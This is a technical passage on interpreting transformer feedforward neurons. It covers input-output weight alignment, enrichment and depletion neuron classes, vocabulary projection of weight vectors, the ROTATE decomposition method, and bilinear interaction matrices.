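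Oh and colleagues provide more systematic evidence from ungated GELU models that they trained. In models of 4 to 12 layers, nearly all early neurons have output weights that oppose their input weights, and this opposition grows until just before the middle of the model. The share of strengthening neurons then rises to between 25 and 50 percent in the second half. In their largest model, which has 24 layers and 405 million parameters, 83 percent of neurons have output weights that oppose their average response gradient, which Oh and colleagues use in place of the raw input row.

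Training creates this alignment, since the signs are evenly split at the start. Oh and colleagues tested whether the pairing of inputs with outputs matters by shuffling the output columns among a block's neurons, 999 times, while keeping every vector unchanged. They scored each version by how close the block's Jacobian $J$, the matrix of its responses to small input changes, is to its own transpose:

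$$C(J)=\frac{\langle J,J^\top\rangle}{\|J\|^2}.$$

A neuron whose output points along its input direction, or directly opposite to it, contributes a symmetric term and raises the score. The actual pairing scored higher than every shuffled version in every trained model, including models with SwiGLU blocks.

They also shuffled the columns of a partly trained model and then resumed training. Each input row's new column moved toward the one that row would have had without the shuffle, while the rows barely changed. When the shuffle came in the earlier part of training, the loss recovered fully, even though the columns only reached a cosine of about 0.5 with those of an undisturbed run. So training regularly produces this pairing of rows and columns, but a model can reach the same loss with a different one.

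The opposed sign depends on real language. It appeared with web text, stories, news and books, but not when Oh and colleagues shuffled the tokens of web text, which kept each token's frequency the same.

Gated and ungated models differ partly because the comparison uses different sets of weights, since GPT-2's input rows correspond to Llama's gate rows and not to its up-projection rows. The two kinds of block can also do similar things with opposite weights. *Closed Gates Leak* reports that the ungated Pythia-160m removes about 36 percent of what the previous layer wrote, which is within the range of several gated models, but it does so with opposed weights instead of closed gates.

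### The enrichment and depletion hypothesis

Gerstner and Schütze's reading of the early-middle layers rests on four premises:

1. Conditional enrichment neurons are the most common aligned neurons in these layers.
2. When such a neuron is active, it adds a direction similar to the one it reads but not identical to it.
3. Similar directions in the residual stream stand for related concepts.
4. Layers at this depth add related concepts to the representation of a subject. Geva and colleagues found in 2023 that this is one of the first steps when a model recalls a fact.

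They conclude that conditional enrichment neurons are largely responsible for this step. A neuron might, for example, read "Ireland" and add "Dublin". They make a similar argument about depletion neurons, which are concentrated at the end of the model. Lad and colleagues describe a stage there that removes attributes not needed for predicting the next token, and depletion neurons would be a natural way to do that.

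The survey supports the premise about frequency well. It also supports the claim that neurons add something new, since up-down cosines in the main cluster are clearly below 1, and input-output cosines in GPT-2 rarely exceed 0.8 in absolute value. The evidence that similar directions represent related concepts is weaker, and Gerstner and Schütze caution that nearly orthogonal vectors can represent very similar concepts. The fourth premise shows only that the neurons and the recall step occur at about the same depth, which would also be true if other neurons or attention performed the recall.

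Their six main examples can't fill this gap, because all of them come from layers 28 to 31 of a 32-layer model. For most classes, they picked the neuron with the sharpest effect on particular tokens, which favors interpretable cases. In the enrichment and conditional enrichment examples, input and output concern the same word, so those neurons reinforce a prediction rather than add a related concept.

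Some less formal examples from layer 4 fit the hypothesis better. They include conditional enrichment neurons that activate on place names:

- Neuron 4.5772 activates on "Egypt". All three of its weight vectors match "Egypt" in the model's input vocabulary, and its output favors "ian", as in "Egyptian".
- Neuron 4.10995 activates on "Massachusetts", and its vectors match both "Massachusetts" and "Boston".

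These are suggestive, but Gerstner and Schütze noticed many of them because they responded strongly to a name, and mostly examined only their weights.

For the late layers, they compared the classes with categories based on output weights alone. About half of OLMo-7B's 243 typical depletion neurons either have a sharp effect on a small set of tokens or divide the vocabulary into promoted and suppressed tokens, compared with only 0.2 percent of typical conditional enrichment neurons. Depletion neurons are therefore much more likely to act directly on the prediction, as the hypothesis requires. But neurons with such outputs are concentrated in the final layers, so depth could explain much of the difference. Depletion can also serve other purposes. The model's only two entropy neurons, which change how confident the prediction is while mostly preserving the ranking of tokens, are conditional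 depletion neurons.

A much stronger test would be to remove the neurons of one class and measure the effect on factual recall, but Gerstner and Schütze left such experiments for later work. A September 2026 follow-up with Hilal AlQuabeh and Kentaro Inui, *Weakening Neurons*, divides neurons into strengthening and weakening ones. According to its title, the weakening ones have "outsize influence". According to Oh and colleagues, the follow-up compares the cosines with those of mismatched pairs, a baseline that a fixed threshold lacks.

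### What closed gates do to enrichment

The class names describe what a neuron does when its gate is open. When the gate is closed, a conditional enrichment neuron subtracts a little of what it reads.

*Closed Gates Leak* examined ten gated models and found that between 62 and 83 percent of gates are closed at a given token. It calls a neuron strengthening if the dot product of its up-projection row and down-projection column is positive, however small. In the early and middle layers, 53 to 91 percent of neurons are strengthening. This agrees with the 12-model survey about the weights, but because most gates are closed, most of these neurons are in their weakening state at any one time.

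This is more pronounced because, as Gerstner and Schütze found in OLMo-7B, neurons with higher up-down cosines tend to have open gates less often. Their sample code computes the correlation within layer 15 alone, so the correlation it measures can't be a side effect of differences between early and late layers. A positive cosine with a closed gate and a negative cosine with an open gate both reduce the reading along the up-projection row, and the correlation makes these two combinations more common. The "again" neuron, with its opposed weights and usually open gate, is an example of the second.

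In the early and middle layers, a gated block therefore subtracts 15 to 46 percent of what it reads, averaged over directions, according to *Closed Gates Leak*. Open strengthening neurons amplify what the previous layer wrote, but only by 1 to 7 percent on average, and the closed ones outweigh them.

Layers may still enrich particular concepts. A few directions can be strongly amplified without this showing in an average over all directions, and between a fifth and a third of individual directions are amplified. For example, a neuron for Egypt could add related concepts strongly when the text mentions Egypt and subtract a small amount of the same direction elsewhere, which would be consistent with both sets of results. But the results show that positive up-down cosines alone are not enough to infer that a layer mainly strengthens its input.

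In OLMo-1B, Oh and colleagues ranked the neurons in each layer by the dot product of their average response gradient and their output column, and examined the 16 strongest. These neurons weaken the direction they respond to in nearly every layer and strengthen it only in the last. This reverses the order one would expect from the raw weights, which suggest strengthening in the earliest layers. However, the comparison covers only a few neurons per layer, and the response direction includes the gate row as well as the up-projection row.

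The cancellation between adjacent layers also resembles depletion and could be read as removing unwanted concepts, but in the layers tested it doesn't single out what the previous layer just wrote. Patrawala and colleagues proposed in 2025 that each layer adds candidate features and the next layer selectively removes some of them. *Closed Gates Leak* tested this selectivity by comparing a block's response to the previous layer's output at the same token with its response to that layer's output at a different token. In all ten gated models, the block reduced the same-token output less than the different-token output. The measurements stop about five eighths of the way through each model, so they don't cover the late layers, where most depletion neurons are.

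During OLMo-1B's training, the amount by which a block reduced the previous layer's output grew from almost nothing at 2 billion tokens to about 30 percent at 3 trillion. The reduction came first from open neurons with opposed weights and later mainly from closed strengthening neurons.

To test the role of closed gates, *Closed Gates Leak* continued training Qwen2.5-0.5B while gradually removing the negative part of SiLU. The average cosine between the outputs of adjacent layers rose from −0.18 to 0.02, so the cancellation disappeared. The same training with an unchanged SiLU left it at −0.17. Removing the negative part raised the loss by 0.165, so the trained model relied on closed-gate subtraction. But small models, at least, can learn to do without it, since models of 51 million parameters trained without the negative part from the start had about the same loss as ordinary ones.

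## Reading weight vectors as lists of vocabulary tokens

Each of a neuron's weight vectors has the same dimension as a token embedding, so one can score every token in the vocabulary against it and list the highest and lowest scorers. This works reasonably well for down-projection columns, because their scores correspond to effects on the model's prediction. It is less reliable for up-projection rows, whose scores describe responses to idealized inputs. The most careful tests so far cover gate rows and down-projection columns, not up-projection rows.

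### Keys and values

The method comes from *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020), which describes the two-matrix block as a memory. Each input row is a key, the matching output column is its value, and the neuron's activation is the coefficient that multiplies the value. Geva and colleagues proposed that each key detects a pattern in the text and that its value promotes tokens likely to follow that pattern. To test the claim about keys, they picked 160 at random from a 16-layer ReLU model trained on Wikipedia. For each key, a graduate student looked for patterns in the 25 pieces of text with the largest coefficients. The student found at least one pattern for every key, and 3.6 on average. One key in layer 1 responded to text ending in "substitutes", and one in layer 16 to text about television shows.

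The evidence about values was weaker. Geva and colleagues compared each value's highest-scoring token with the token that came next in the text that most activated its key. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10, and in higher layers the match rate rose to only 3.5 percent. Random guessing would give 0.0004 percent, so the upper-layer values carry information about the next token, but a single value rarely predicts it.

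*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still describes the two-matrix block in these terms. A later section covers the paper's comparison with sparse autoencoders.

In a gated block, the values can still be interpreted as they are in an ungated block, but the keys cannot. The output is still a sum of fixed columns, each multiplied by a coefficient, but each coefficient now depends on two rows and can be strongly negative. A neuron can therefore promote its column's tokens in response to one pattern and suppress them in response to another.

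The texts that activate a gated neuron most reflect its gate and up-projection rows together. To learn what the up-projection row contributes, one can collect texts that produce extreme up-projection values, as GLUScope does, or try to interpret the row's weights directly.

### How vocabulary projection works

Let $e_t$ be the output embedding of token $t$, the vector whose dot product with the final normalized residual stream gives the token's logit (its score before the model converts scores to probabilities). Vocabulary projection computes $e_t\cdot w$ for a weight vector $w$ and every token $t$, then sorts the tokens by this value. Gemma 2 2B has 256,000 tokens in its vocabulary, and people usually read only the top 20 to 50 for each weight vector.

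Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, explain why this suits output columns. A neuron with activation $a$ adds $a\,w_{\text{down}}$ to the stream. Leaving aside normalization and the effects on later layers, this changes the logit of token $t$ by

$$a\,(e_t\cdot w_{\text{down}}).$$

The score in parentheses depends only on the weights, and the activation depends on the text. If the score is 0.5 and the activation is 2, the token's probability grows by a factor of $e^{1}\approx2.7$ before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. An activation of −2 shrinks it by the same factor.

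Graduate students then labeled the top 30 tokens of randomly chosen columns in the Wikipedia model and in GPT-2. A token counted as fitting a concept if it shared a pattern with at least three others on the list.

| Vector projected | Wikipedia model | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Output columns | 55.1% | 37% |
| Random vectors with the same mean and spread | 22.7% | 16% |

One GPT-2 column, for example, had "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda" near the top. The columns are clearly more coherent than random vectors, but most of GPT-2's top tokens fit no concept, and the students found patterns even in the random vectors. Geva and colleagues found better evidence that the columns matter when they increased the coefficients of only 10 columns and cut the toxicity of GPT-2's text by almost half.

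### Why input rows are harder to read

The score $e_t\cdot w_{\text{up}}$ is the up value the neuron would have if its normalized input were exactly $e_t$, although real inputs mix many directions. The score can't be an effect on the prediction, because an up-projection row writes nothing to the residual stream.

Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, offer a justification for projecting input rows anyway. Let $U$ be the matrix whose rows are the output embeddings, so that $Ux$ lists the score of every token for the current stream. Because the vocabulary is larger than the model width, there is normally a matrix $L$ with $LU=I$. For any input row $w$,

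$$w\cdot x=w\cdot(LUx)=(L^\top w)\cdot(Ux).$$

The row's response is therefore a weighted sum of the tokens' current scores, with weights $L^\top w$. These weights would be a natural way to read an input row, but ordinary vocabulary projection computes $Uw$ instead. The two agree, up to scale, if $U^\top$ can replace $L$, which requires $U^\top U$ to be a multiple of the identity matrix.

They can disagree about which token matters most. Suppose the model has width two and two tokens, with embeddings $(2,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and the row is $(1,1)$. Vocabulary projection gives scores of 2 and 1, so the first token looks more important. But for a stream $(x_1,x_2)$, the tokens' current scores are $2x_1$ and $x_2$, and the row's response is

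$$x_1+x_2=\tfrac12(2x_1)+1\,(x_2).$$

By this measure, the row gives the second token twice the weight of the first.

Dar and colleagues use $U^\top$ in practice because people read only the top of the list. They found that the top entries under the pseudo-inverse, the standard exact choice of $L$, represent the vector poorly, while those under $U^\top$ represent it fairly well in GPT-2 medium. This finding is empirical and covers one kind of model, so it may not hold for up-projection rows in Llama.

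The sign of an up-projection row is arbitrary, so either end of its token list could count as the top unless one also checks the down-projection column.

### Early layers and separate embeddings

The output embedding describes what directions mean at the end of the model. Near the start, the residual stream is still close to the input embedding of the current token. GPT-2 and Gemma 2 use the same matrix for both embeddings, so a token has the same direction at both ends of the model. Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo-7B use separate matrices, so output-embedding scores can be a poor guide to their early layers.

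Gerstner and Schütze encountered this in layer 4 of OLMo-7B. Neuron 4.6517 activates on "Ireland". When compared with output embeddings, its up-projection row matches "Irish" and "Dublin" among many other tokens. With input embeddings, "Ireland" is among the top tokens for all three of the neuron's weight vectors. Neuron 4.10882 activates on "Italy", and with input embeddings its gate row and negated up-projection row both match "Italy" and "Rome".

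Sharing one matrix doesn't guarantee that the layers in between use the same directions for the same words. Geva and colleagues suggest that a change of directions could explain why values in their model's lower layers failed to predict the next token. Coherent lists don't rule this out. The 2022 experiment found that between 20 and 65 percent of the top tokens in each layer of GPT-2 fit a concept, but it didn't compare those tokens with the actual next word.

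### Up-projection rows in the last layers

Gerstner and Schütze also projected up-projection rows directly in their six main examples from the last four layers of OLMo-7B. In four of these neurons, the up-projection row resembles the output column or its reverse, so its token list adds little new information. The other two are more informative:

- In neuron 30.10972, which promotes or suppresses "when", the up-projection row has "when" at one end of its list and "timing" and "dates" at the other.
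- In neuron 29.4180, which promotes "there", the row has "here" and "in" at the top. Gerstner and Schütze found no clear theme at the bottom.

By Gerstner and Schütze's threshold, however, only 1,729 of the model's 352,256 neurons (about 0.5 percent) have output columns that act on such specific sets of tokens. Readable lists for these neurons are therefore weak evidence that a typical up-projection row can be read the same way.

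### Kurtosis and ROTATE

Many rows are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts, and their token lists look jumbled. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, April 2026) introduced ROTATE, which searches near a weight vector for directions with more coherent token lists.

The search uses kurtosis, a measure of how much a distribution's spread comes from rare extreme values. For a vector whose token scores $z$ have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, kurtosis is the average of $((z-\mu)/\sigma)^4$, minus 3 so that a normal distribution has kurtosis zero. The kurtosis would be about 995 if one token in a thousand scored 1 and the rest scored 0, but −2 if half scored 1 and half scored 0. High kurtosis therefore indicates that a few tokens have scores far from the rest.

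Avrahamy and colleagues checked whether high kurtosis goes with a single concept, using output columns that earlier researchers had linked to single concepts in Llama 2 7B and OLMo-7B. The median column in this set had higher kurtosis than 90 percent of random columns from the same layers in Llama, and 95 percent in OLMo. This test is partly circular, since these columns were known for their coherent vocabulary projections. High kurtosis can also arise without any concept. Tokens that rarely occurred in training can have embeddings of extreme length, and the search often settled on these tokens until Avrahamy and colleagues excluded them.

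ROTATE works in repeated rounds:

1. It reflects the weight vector $w$ in a plane perpendicular to a trainable vector $h$, which gives a new vector $v$ of the same length:

$$v=w-2\,\frac{h\cdot w}{\|h\|^2}\,h.$$

2. It adjusts $h$ by gradient descent to minimize

$$\mathcal{L}=-\lambda\log\big(1+\mathrm{Kurt}(Uv)\big)+1-\cos(w,v).$$

The first term rewards high kurtosis, the rest penalizes moving away from $w$, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. The result is a "vocabulary channel".

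3. It sets the scores of the channel's most extreme tokens to zero in all later rounds, so that the next search finds something else.

Although ROTATE is named for rotations, it needs only a single reflection to turn $w$ into any vector $v$ of the same length, by taking $h=w-v$, so it searches over all directions. As expected, using two reflections, which make a true rotation, gave practically the same results. The masking in step 3 is essential because without it the search kept finding the same direction. In 50 gate rows from Gemma 2 2B, 20 rounds accounted for 78 percent of a row's length with masking and 19 percent without it.

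After 50 rounds, the channels together reconstruct a row with a cosine above 0.95. This is weaker evidence of a correct decomposition than it seems, because the loss pulls every channel toward the row. Even 50 equally long vectors that each had a cosine of 0.5 with the row, but were otherwise unrelated, would have a sum with a cosine of 0.97 with it. More convincing evidence is that four runs from different starting points found closely matching channels, with an average cosine of 0.9.

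### Tests on gate rows and output columns

Avrahamy and colleagues tested ROTATE on 100 random neurons from each of two layers in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B-it. A language model described each channel from its top 50 tokens and a few texts that activated it strongly. The main tests then scored the descriptions of gate-row channels in two ways:

- **Faithfulness** is the share of channels whose description predicts activation. A language model wrote 40 sentences that fit the description and 40 unrelated ones, and the channel passed if the first set activated the neuron significantly more.
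- **Completeness** is the share of strongly activating texts that a language model could match to the right channel description, given four wrong ones from other neurons. Guessing would score 0.20.

For comparison, they used sparse autoencoders (SAEs), separately trained networks that represent activations using a few active features from a large learned set. They took the 15 SAE features that best matched each gate row and described those features in two ways, which produced the ranges in the table.

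| | Llama, layer 18 | Llama, layer 22 | Gemma, layer 4 | Gemma, layer 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, ROTATE | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Faithfulness, SAE | 0.45–0.49 | 0.41–0.46 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.35–0.37 |
| Faithfulness, random | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| Completeness, ROTATE | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Completeness, SAE | 0.40–0.44 | 0.40–0.41 | 0.36–0.42 | 0.42–0.49 |

ROTATE scores highest in every column, though more than half of its channel descriptions in Gemma failed the faithfulness test. The scores also depend on the layer. In a separate test on layer 8 of Llama, completeness was only 0.36. The descriptions are based partly on example texts, so the scores don't measure the token lists alone. But one of the SAE baselines used the same kind of texts, so the texts can't explain ROTATE's lead over that baseline.

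An ablation test matched each strongly activating text to the channel most aligned with its input $x$, then removed single channels from the neuron's gate row $w$. Removing the matched channel drove the neuron's activation toward zero, while removing a different one left it nearly unchanged. This contrast follows partly from the design, because removing a unit-length channel $v$ lowers the gate value by $(w\cdot v)(v\cdot x)$, and the matching picks the channel with the largest $v\cdot x$.

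The output-column test avoids this matching. Avrahamy and colleagues replaced a token in a prompt with an output column and recorded the words the model produced. Removing a channel from the column made that channel's top tokens 87 to 90 percent less frequent. Removing a different channel instead made them 14 to 24 percent more frequent on average, with large variation.

### ROTATE on up-projection rows

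None of these tests covered up-projection rows. Avrahamy and colleagues chose the gate because its activation is mostly positive, which simplifies the analysis. They wrote that the method applies equally to up-projection rows. "Mostly positive" makes sense only for the large outputs, since most gates are closed on any given token.

Two examples of decomposed up-projection rows are easy to read. The row for neuron 6528 in layer 18 of Gemma has one channel for riding, one for horses and donkeys, and one for the word fragment "gl". The row for neuron 496 in layer 18 of Llama has channels that include instructions, loyalty and control, while the same neuron's output column has channels that include following, orders and submission.

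The ROTATE paper also used these channels to describe whole neurons. For each of 150 Llama neurons, a language model merged the descriptions of 25 gate channels and 25 up-projection channels into one description. Another model judged which of two descriptions better explained a given text. On moderately activating texts, ROTATE's descriptions won 63 to 69 percent of comparisons against descriptions built from the most strongly activating texts. They roughly tied with a baseline that combined the most strongly activating texts with raw token lists when activations were strongest, and did better than it when activations were weaker.

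The judge's instructions probably helped ROTATE, because a description could win if any one of its themes fit the text. For a neuron in layer 22, the ROTATE description covered sleep, bursting, hanging and code that filters arrays. On a piece of C++ code, it beat a description that was mainly about sleep.

The most specific evidence about up-projection channels is a preliminary comparison on 20 Llama neurons, in which Avrahamy and colleagues used different sets of channels to describe what activates each neuron positively.

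| Channels used | Win rate |
|---|---|
| All gate channels, up-projection channels with mainly positive extreme scores | 78.3% |
| All gate channels, all up-projection channels | 35.0% |
| Gate channels with mainly positive extreme scores, all up-projection channels | 31.7% |

Filtering the up-projection channels by sign helped greatly, while filtering the gate channels didn't, so the benefit doesn't come only from having fewer channels. We would expect this if the up value sets the sign of the activation. The sample is small, but the result suggests that up-projection channels contain usable information about when a neuron activates positively.

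### From a high score to a concept

Suppose "horse", "donkey" and "mule" are the highest-scoring tokens for an up-projection row. Concluding that the row represents riding animals requires assuming that the model represents these words in the same directions as the output embeddings do. This assumption is most plausible in late layers, and in early layers of models that use the same embeddings for input and output.

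This reading also assumes that large up values come from inputs about these animals. Avrahamy and colleagues tested the corresponding assumption for gate rows by splitting the raw token ranking into successive lists of 50 and describing each list. In 20 Gemma neurons, these descriptions had a faithfulness of 0.10 and a completeness of 0.04, both below the 0.20 expected from guessing. This is a strong reason not to treat a raw ranking as a description of a row, though it doesn't show that the first list is useless, because lists from further down the ranking may have lowered the average.

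ROTATE's channels use different tokens from the raw list, so they don't support reading the weights that way. In 20 gate rows from Gemma, 97.1 percent of the channels' top tokens were outside the row's own top 200. Their median rank was 122,302 out of 256,000, close to the middle. Avrahamy and colleagues take this as a sign that ROTATE finds what the raw list misses. It also means that the row's own scores can't justify a channel's tokens. Only tests of the neuron's behavior can do that, and nobody has reported such tests for individual up-projection channels.

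Two rows can also have similar top tokens but respond to quite different inputs, because the top tokens don't determine most of the row. For example, the gate and up-projection rows of neuron 29.4180 both have "here" at the top of their lists, yet they are nearly orthogonal.

Even a correct reading of an up-projection row doesn't reveal the sign of the neuron's response or what that response does. For example, neuron 9005 in layer 18 of Gemma activates negatively on phrases such as "it wasn't until 1817". Its gate and up-projection rows both have a channel for "until", and the word appears in the up-projection row's list, but the up value on that phrase is −2.25. The negative activation then subtracts the down-projection column, and this promotes words at the negative end of the column's channels, including "until", "wasn't" and "waiting".

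## The block as a set of quadratic forms

A gated block uses an up-projection row only in a product with the gate's output, so one can argue that the row has no meaning apart from its gate row, and that the real unit is a pair of input directions. Vocabulary projection, by contrast, interprets the row by itself. The argument is exact for bilinear blocks, which have no gate function. In a SwiGLU block, it is a good approximation for neurons whose gate inputs are large and positive, and a poor one for the rest. SwiGLU's gate function also distinguishes individual neurons and gives the up-projection row a different role from the gate row.

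### From rows to interaction matrices

In a bilinear block, neuron $i$ adds $g_i\,u_i\,w_{\text{down},i}$ to the output. Choose an output direction $r$, such as the output embedding of a token. The amount the block writes along $r$ is

$$r\cdot\mathrm{FFN}(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{m}(r\cdot w_{\text{down},i})\,(w_{\text{gate},i}\cdot x)\,(w_{\text{up},i}\cdot x).$$

Multiplying out the last two factors gives a weighted sum over pairs of input coordinates. The weight on $x_jx_k$ is entry $(j,k)$ of the matrix $w_{\text{gate},i}\,w_{\text{up},i}^\top$. Entry $(k,j)$ multiplies the same product, so only the sum of the two entries matters, and one can replace both with their average:

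$$M_i=\tfrac12\big(w_{\text{gate},i}\,w_{\text{up},i}^\top+w_{\text{up},i}\,w_{\text{gate},i}^\top\big).$$

Adding up the neurons gives a single matrix for the direction $r$:

$$Q_r=\sum_{i=1}^{m}(r\cdot w_{\text{down},i})\,M_i,\qquad r\cdot\mathrm{FFN}(x)=x^\top Q_r\,x.$$

A function of the form $x^\top Qx$ is called a quadratic form. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues call $Q_r$ an interaction matrix in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025). Stacking the matrices for all output coordinates gives a third-order tensor, a three-dimensional array that describes the whole block. At a width of 4,096, this tensor would have 69 billion entries, so in a large model one would compute $Q_r$ only for chosen directions.

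For the two-coordinate neuron with gate row $(1,0)$ and up-projection row $(0,1)$, $M$ has ½ in its two off-diagonal entries and 0 elsewhere. On the input $(2,3)$, the quadratic form equals $2\times\tfrac12\times2\times3=6$, the product of the two readings.

$M_i$ stays the same if the two rows are swapped. The arbitrary scale and sign of the up-projection row also cancel in $Q_r$, because the row appears there only in a product with the down-projection column. The interaction matrix is therefore better defined than the row, but it describes pairs of inputs and cannot be split into a gate part and an up part.

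### The eigenvectors of one neuron

An eigenvector of a symmetric matrix is a direction that the matrix only stretches, and the eigenvalue is the stretching factor. The eigenvectors $v_j$ can be chosen at right angles to each other with length 1, and the quadratic form then becomes a sum of squares:

$$x^\top Qx=\sum_j\lambda_j\,(v_j\cdot x)^2.$$

The eigenvectors of a single neuron's matrix follow directly from its rows. Let $\hat w_{\text{gate}}$ and $\hat w_{\text{up}}$ be the two rows divided by their lengths. Multiplying $M$ by their sum or difference gives

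$$M(\hat w_{\text{gate}}\pm\hat w_{\text{up}})=\frac{w_{\text{gate}}\cdot w_{\text{up}}\pm\|w_{\text{gate}}\|\,\|w_{\text{up}}\|}{2}\,(\hat w_{\text{gate}}\pm\hat w_{\text{up}}),$$

so the sum and the difference are eigenvectors, and the fraction is the eigenvalue. Every direction orthogonal to both rows has eigenvalue zero. If both rows have length 1, the two eigenvalues depend only on the cosine between them.

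| Cosine between the rows | Eigenvalue of the sum | Eigenvalue of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (identical rows) | 1 | 0 |
| 0.72 (the "again" neuron in GLUScope) | 0.86 | −0.14 |
| 0.48 (the "well" neuron) | 0.74 | −0.26 |
| 0 (orthogonal rows) | 0.5 | −0.5 |

A neuron with identical rows squares one reading, so its activation is never negative. A neuron with orthogonal rows has two equally strong responses of opposite sign. On the input $(2,3)$, the two-coordinate neuron's activation splits into

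$$\tfrac12\left(\tfrac{2+3}{\sqrt2}\right)^2-\tfrac12\left(\tfrac{2-3}{\sqrt2}\right)^2=6.25-0.25=6.$$

For inputs of the same length, the maximum activation is twice as large when the gate and up-projection rows are identical as when they are orthogonal. This matters for the outliers discussed in the next section.

If the rows have equal length, these eigenvectors are the effective input directions that Shabalin and Piotrowski use. A bilinear neuron responds equally to $v$ and $-v$ because it squares the input's component along each eigenvector, but SwiGLU mostly removes the response when the gate value is negative.

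### Reading bilinear models from their weights

In *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability* (2023), Lee Sharkey speculated that bilinear layers could help researchers understand how a model constructs its features, instead of having to list a possibly enormous number of them. Pearce and colleagues developed this idea into a practical method and tested it on models they trained with bilinear blocks.

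Their image classifiers had a single bilinear block with 512 hidden dimensions. For MNIST, they took each digit's row in the final classification layer as $r$ and computed the eigenvectors of $Q_r$. Of the 512 eigenvalues per digit, only a few were far from zero. For the digit 5, the top two positive eigenvectors match the horizontal stroke at the top in slightly different positions, and the next two match the bottom part. The negative eigenvectors match strokes that count against a 5, such as an upward curve at the top right.

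These patterns are reproducible and affect the classifier's output. The top eigenvectors of separately trained models had cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9, and keeping only a handful per digit reduced accuracy by about 0.01 percent. Pearce and colleagues also used the eigenvectors for a digit to construct a pattern that, when added to images, made the model misclassify them as that digit. Adding this pattern lowered accuracy much more than adding the same pattern with its pixels shuffled. The eigenvectors were less clear when the model was trained without noise added to the images, because some of their weight was on stray pixels near the edges.

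Pearce and colleagues tested their method on a task with a known answer, taken from an interpretability challenge. The task was to label an image "true" if it resembled either a particular picture of a 1 or that picture's negative. A bilinear model trained on this task had one large eigenvalue, and its eigenvector matched the hidden picture. One eigenvector is enough because an image and its negative give readings of opposite sign, and squaring removes the sign. They had to train a new model because their method doesn't work on the challenge's original model, which isn't bilinear.

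The language experiments used a six-layer model with 33 million parameters, trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories. Sparse autoencoders trained on the inputs and outputs of its feedforward blocks provided features to use as input and output directions. One output feature in layer 4 is active on words such as "not" and "never", and promotes positive words such as "good" and "safe". The strongest entries in its interaction matrix pair features for negation with features that promote negative words. Features of the same kind interact only weakly with each other, so the output feature needs both kinds, as when "bad" is a likely next word after "not".

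The interaction matrix for this feature has two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66. A sentiment feature alone activates both eigenvectors about equally, and their contributions cancel. When a negation feature is also present, the positive contribution dominates. A single bilinear neuron, which multiplies two readings, could compute the same function as the two eigenvectors together. By the one-neuron formula, the dot product of its two rows would be the sum of the eigenvalues, −0.04, and the product of their lengths would be the difference, 1.28. The cosine between the rows would therefore be −0.03, making them almost orthogonal. But the block doesn't need to contain such a neuron, because the matrix is a sum over all 2,048 of its neurons.

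The approximation from these two eigenvectors has a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's activation, or 0.76 on inputs where the feature is active. Pearce and colleagues say they cherry-picked this circuit. To see whether it was typical, they tested many output features in the TinyStories model and in two models with 162 million and 335 million parameters trained on web text. On inputs where a feature was active, the approximation from a single eigenvector had an average correlation of about 0.65 with the feature's activation, and with two eigenvectors most features exceeded 0.75.

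How simple the interactions look also depends on the output directions. Pearce and colleagues trained five sparse autoencoders on the same layer of the largest model, each for twice as long as the one before. The average correlation with two eigenvectors rose from 0.17 to 0.59, while the reconstruction error fell only from 0.17 to 0.15. The block's weights were the same throughout. Once the output directions are chosen, the weights alone determine the eigenvectors, but in deeper models those directions came from data.

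Pearce and colleagues also caution that an eigenvector can mix several concepts. The eigenvectors of one matrix must be orthogonal, even if the concepts that a block combines are not.

### How much carries over to SwiGLU

A SwiGLU neuron's activation can be written as

$$a=\sigma(g)\,g\,u.$$

This is the bilinear activation multiplied by a factor between 0 and 1. Guy Dar, in the blog post *Brain Dump on Parameter Decompositions, Transcoders, etc.*, uses this to write a SwiGLU block as a bilinear block whose terms each have their own gate. In the notation above, the interaction matrix becomes

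$$Q_r(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sigma(g_i)\,(r\cdot w_{\text{down},i})\,M_i.$$

It now depends on the input, so its eigenvectors are no longer fixed by the weights.

| Gate value | −3 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor $\sigma(g)$ | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

SiLU is within 10 percent of $g$ for gate values above 2.2 and within 1 percent above 4.6. Near zero, SiLU is about $g/2$, so the neuron is nearly bilinear there too, but at half strength. For strongly negative gate values, the bilinear form is a very poor approximation. When the gate and up values are both −3, the bilinear activation is 9, while the SwiGLU activation is 0.43.

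There is also an exact relation between the two kinds of block. The identity that lets two SwiGLU neurons produce an exact product also applies to a single block with opposite inputs. Its outputs for $x$ and $-x$ add up to the output of the bilinear block with the same weights:

$$\mathrm{FFN}_{\text{SwiGLU}}(x)+\mathrm{FFN}_{\text{SwiGLU}}(-x)=\mathrm{FFN}_{\text{bilinear}}(x).$$

For example, the two-coordinate neuron outputs 5.28 on $(2,3)$ and 0.72 on $(-2,-3)$, which add up to 6. The quadratic form therefore captures the block's average output over $x$ and $-x$, but not the difference between the two outputs.

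Dar's appendix to the post uses a similar argument to show that the strongest input directions of the bilinear block remain strong in the SwiGLU block. For any such direction $x$, either $x$ or $-x$ keeps at least half of the bilinear strength. Dar proves this for inputs whose length grows without limit, but normalization prevents such growth in practice. The exact relation extends the result to inputs of any length, because if two numbers add up to $y$, at least one of them must have magnitude at least $|y|/2$.

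The guarantee is still weak because it doesn't determine which of $x$ and $-x$ keeps its strength, and real text may never produce the one that does. As Dar notes, the SwiGLU block may also have stronger directions that the bilinear analysis misses.

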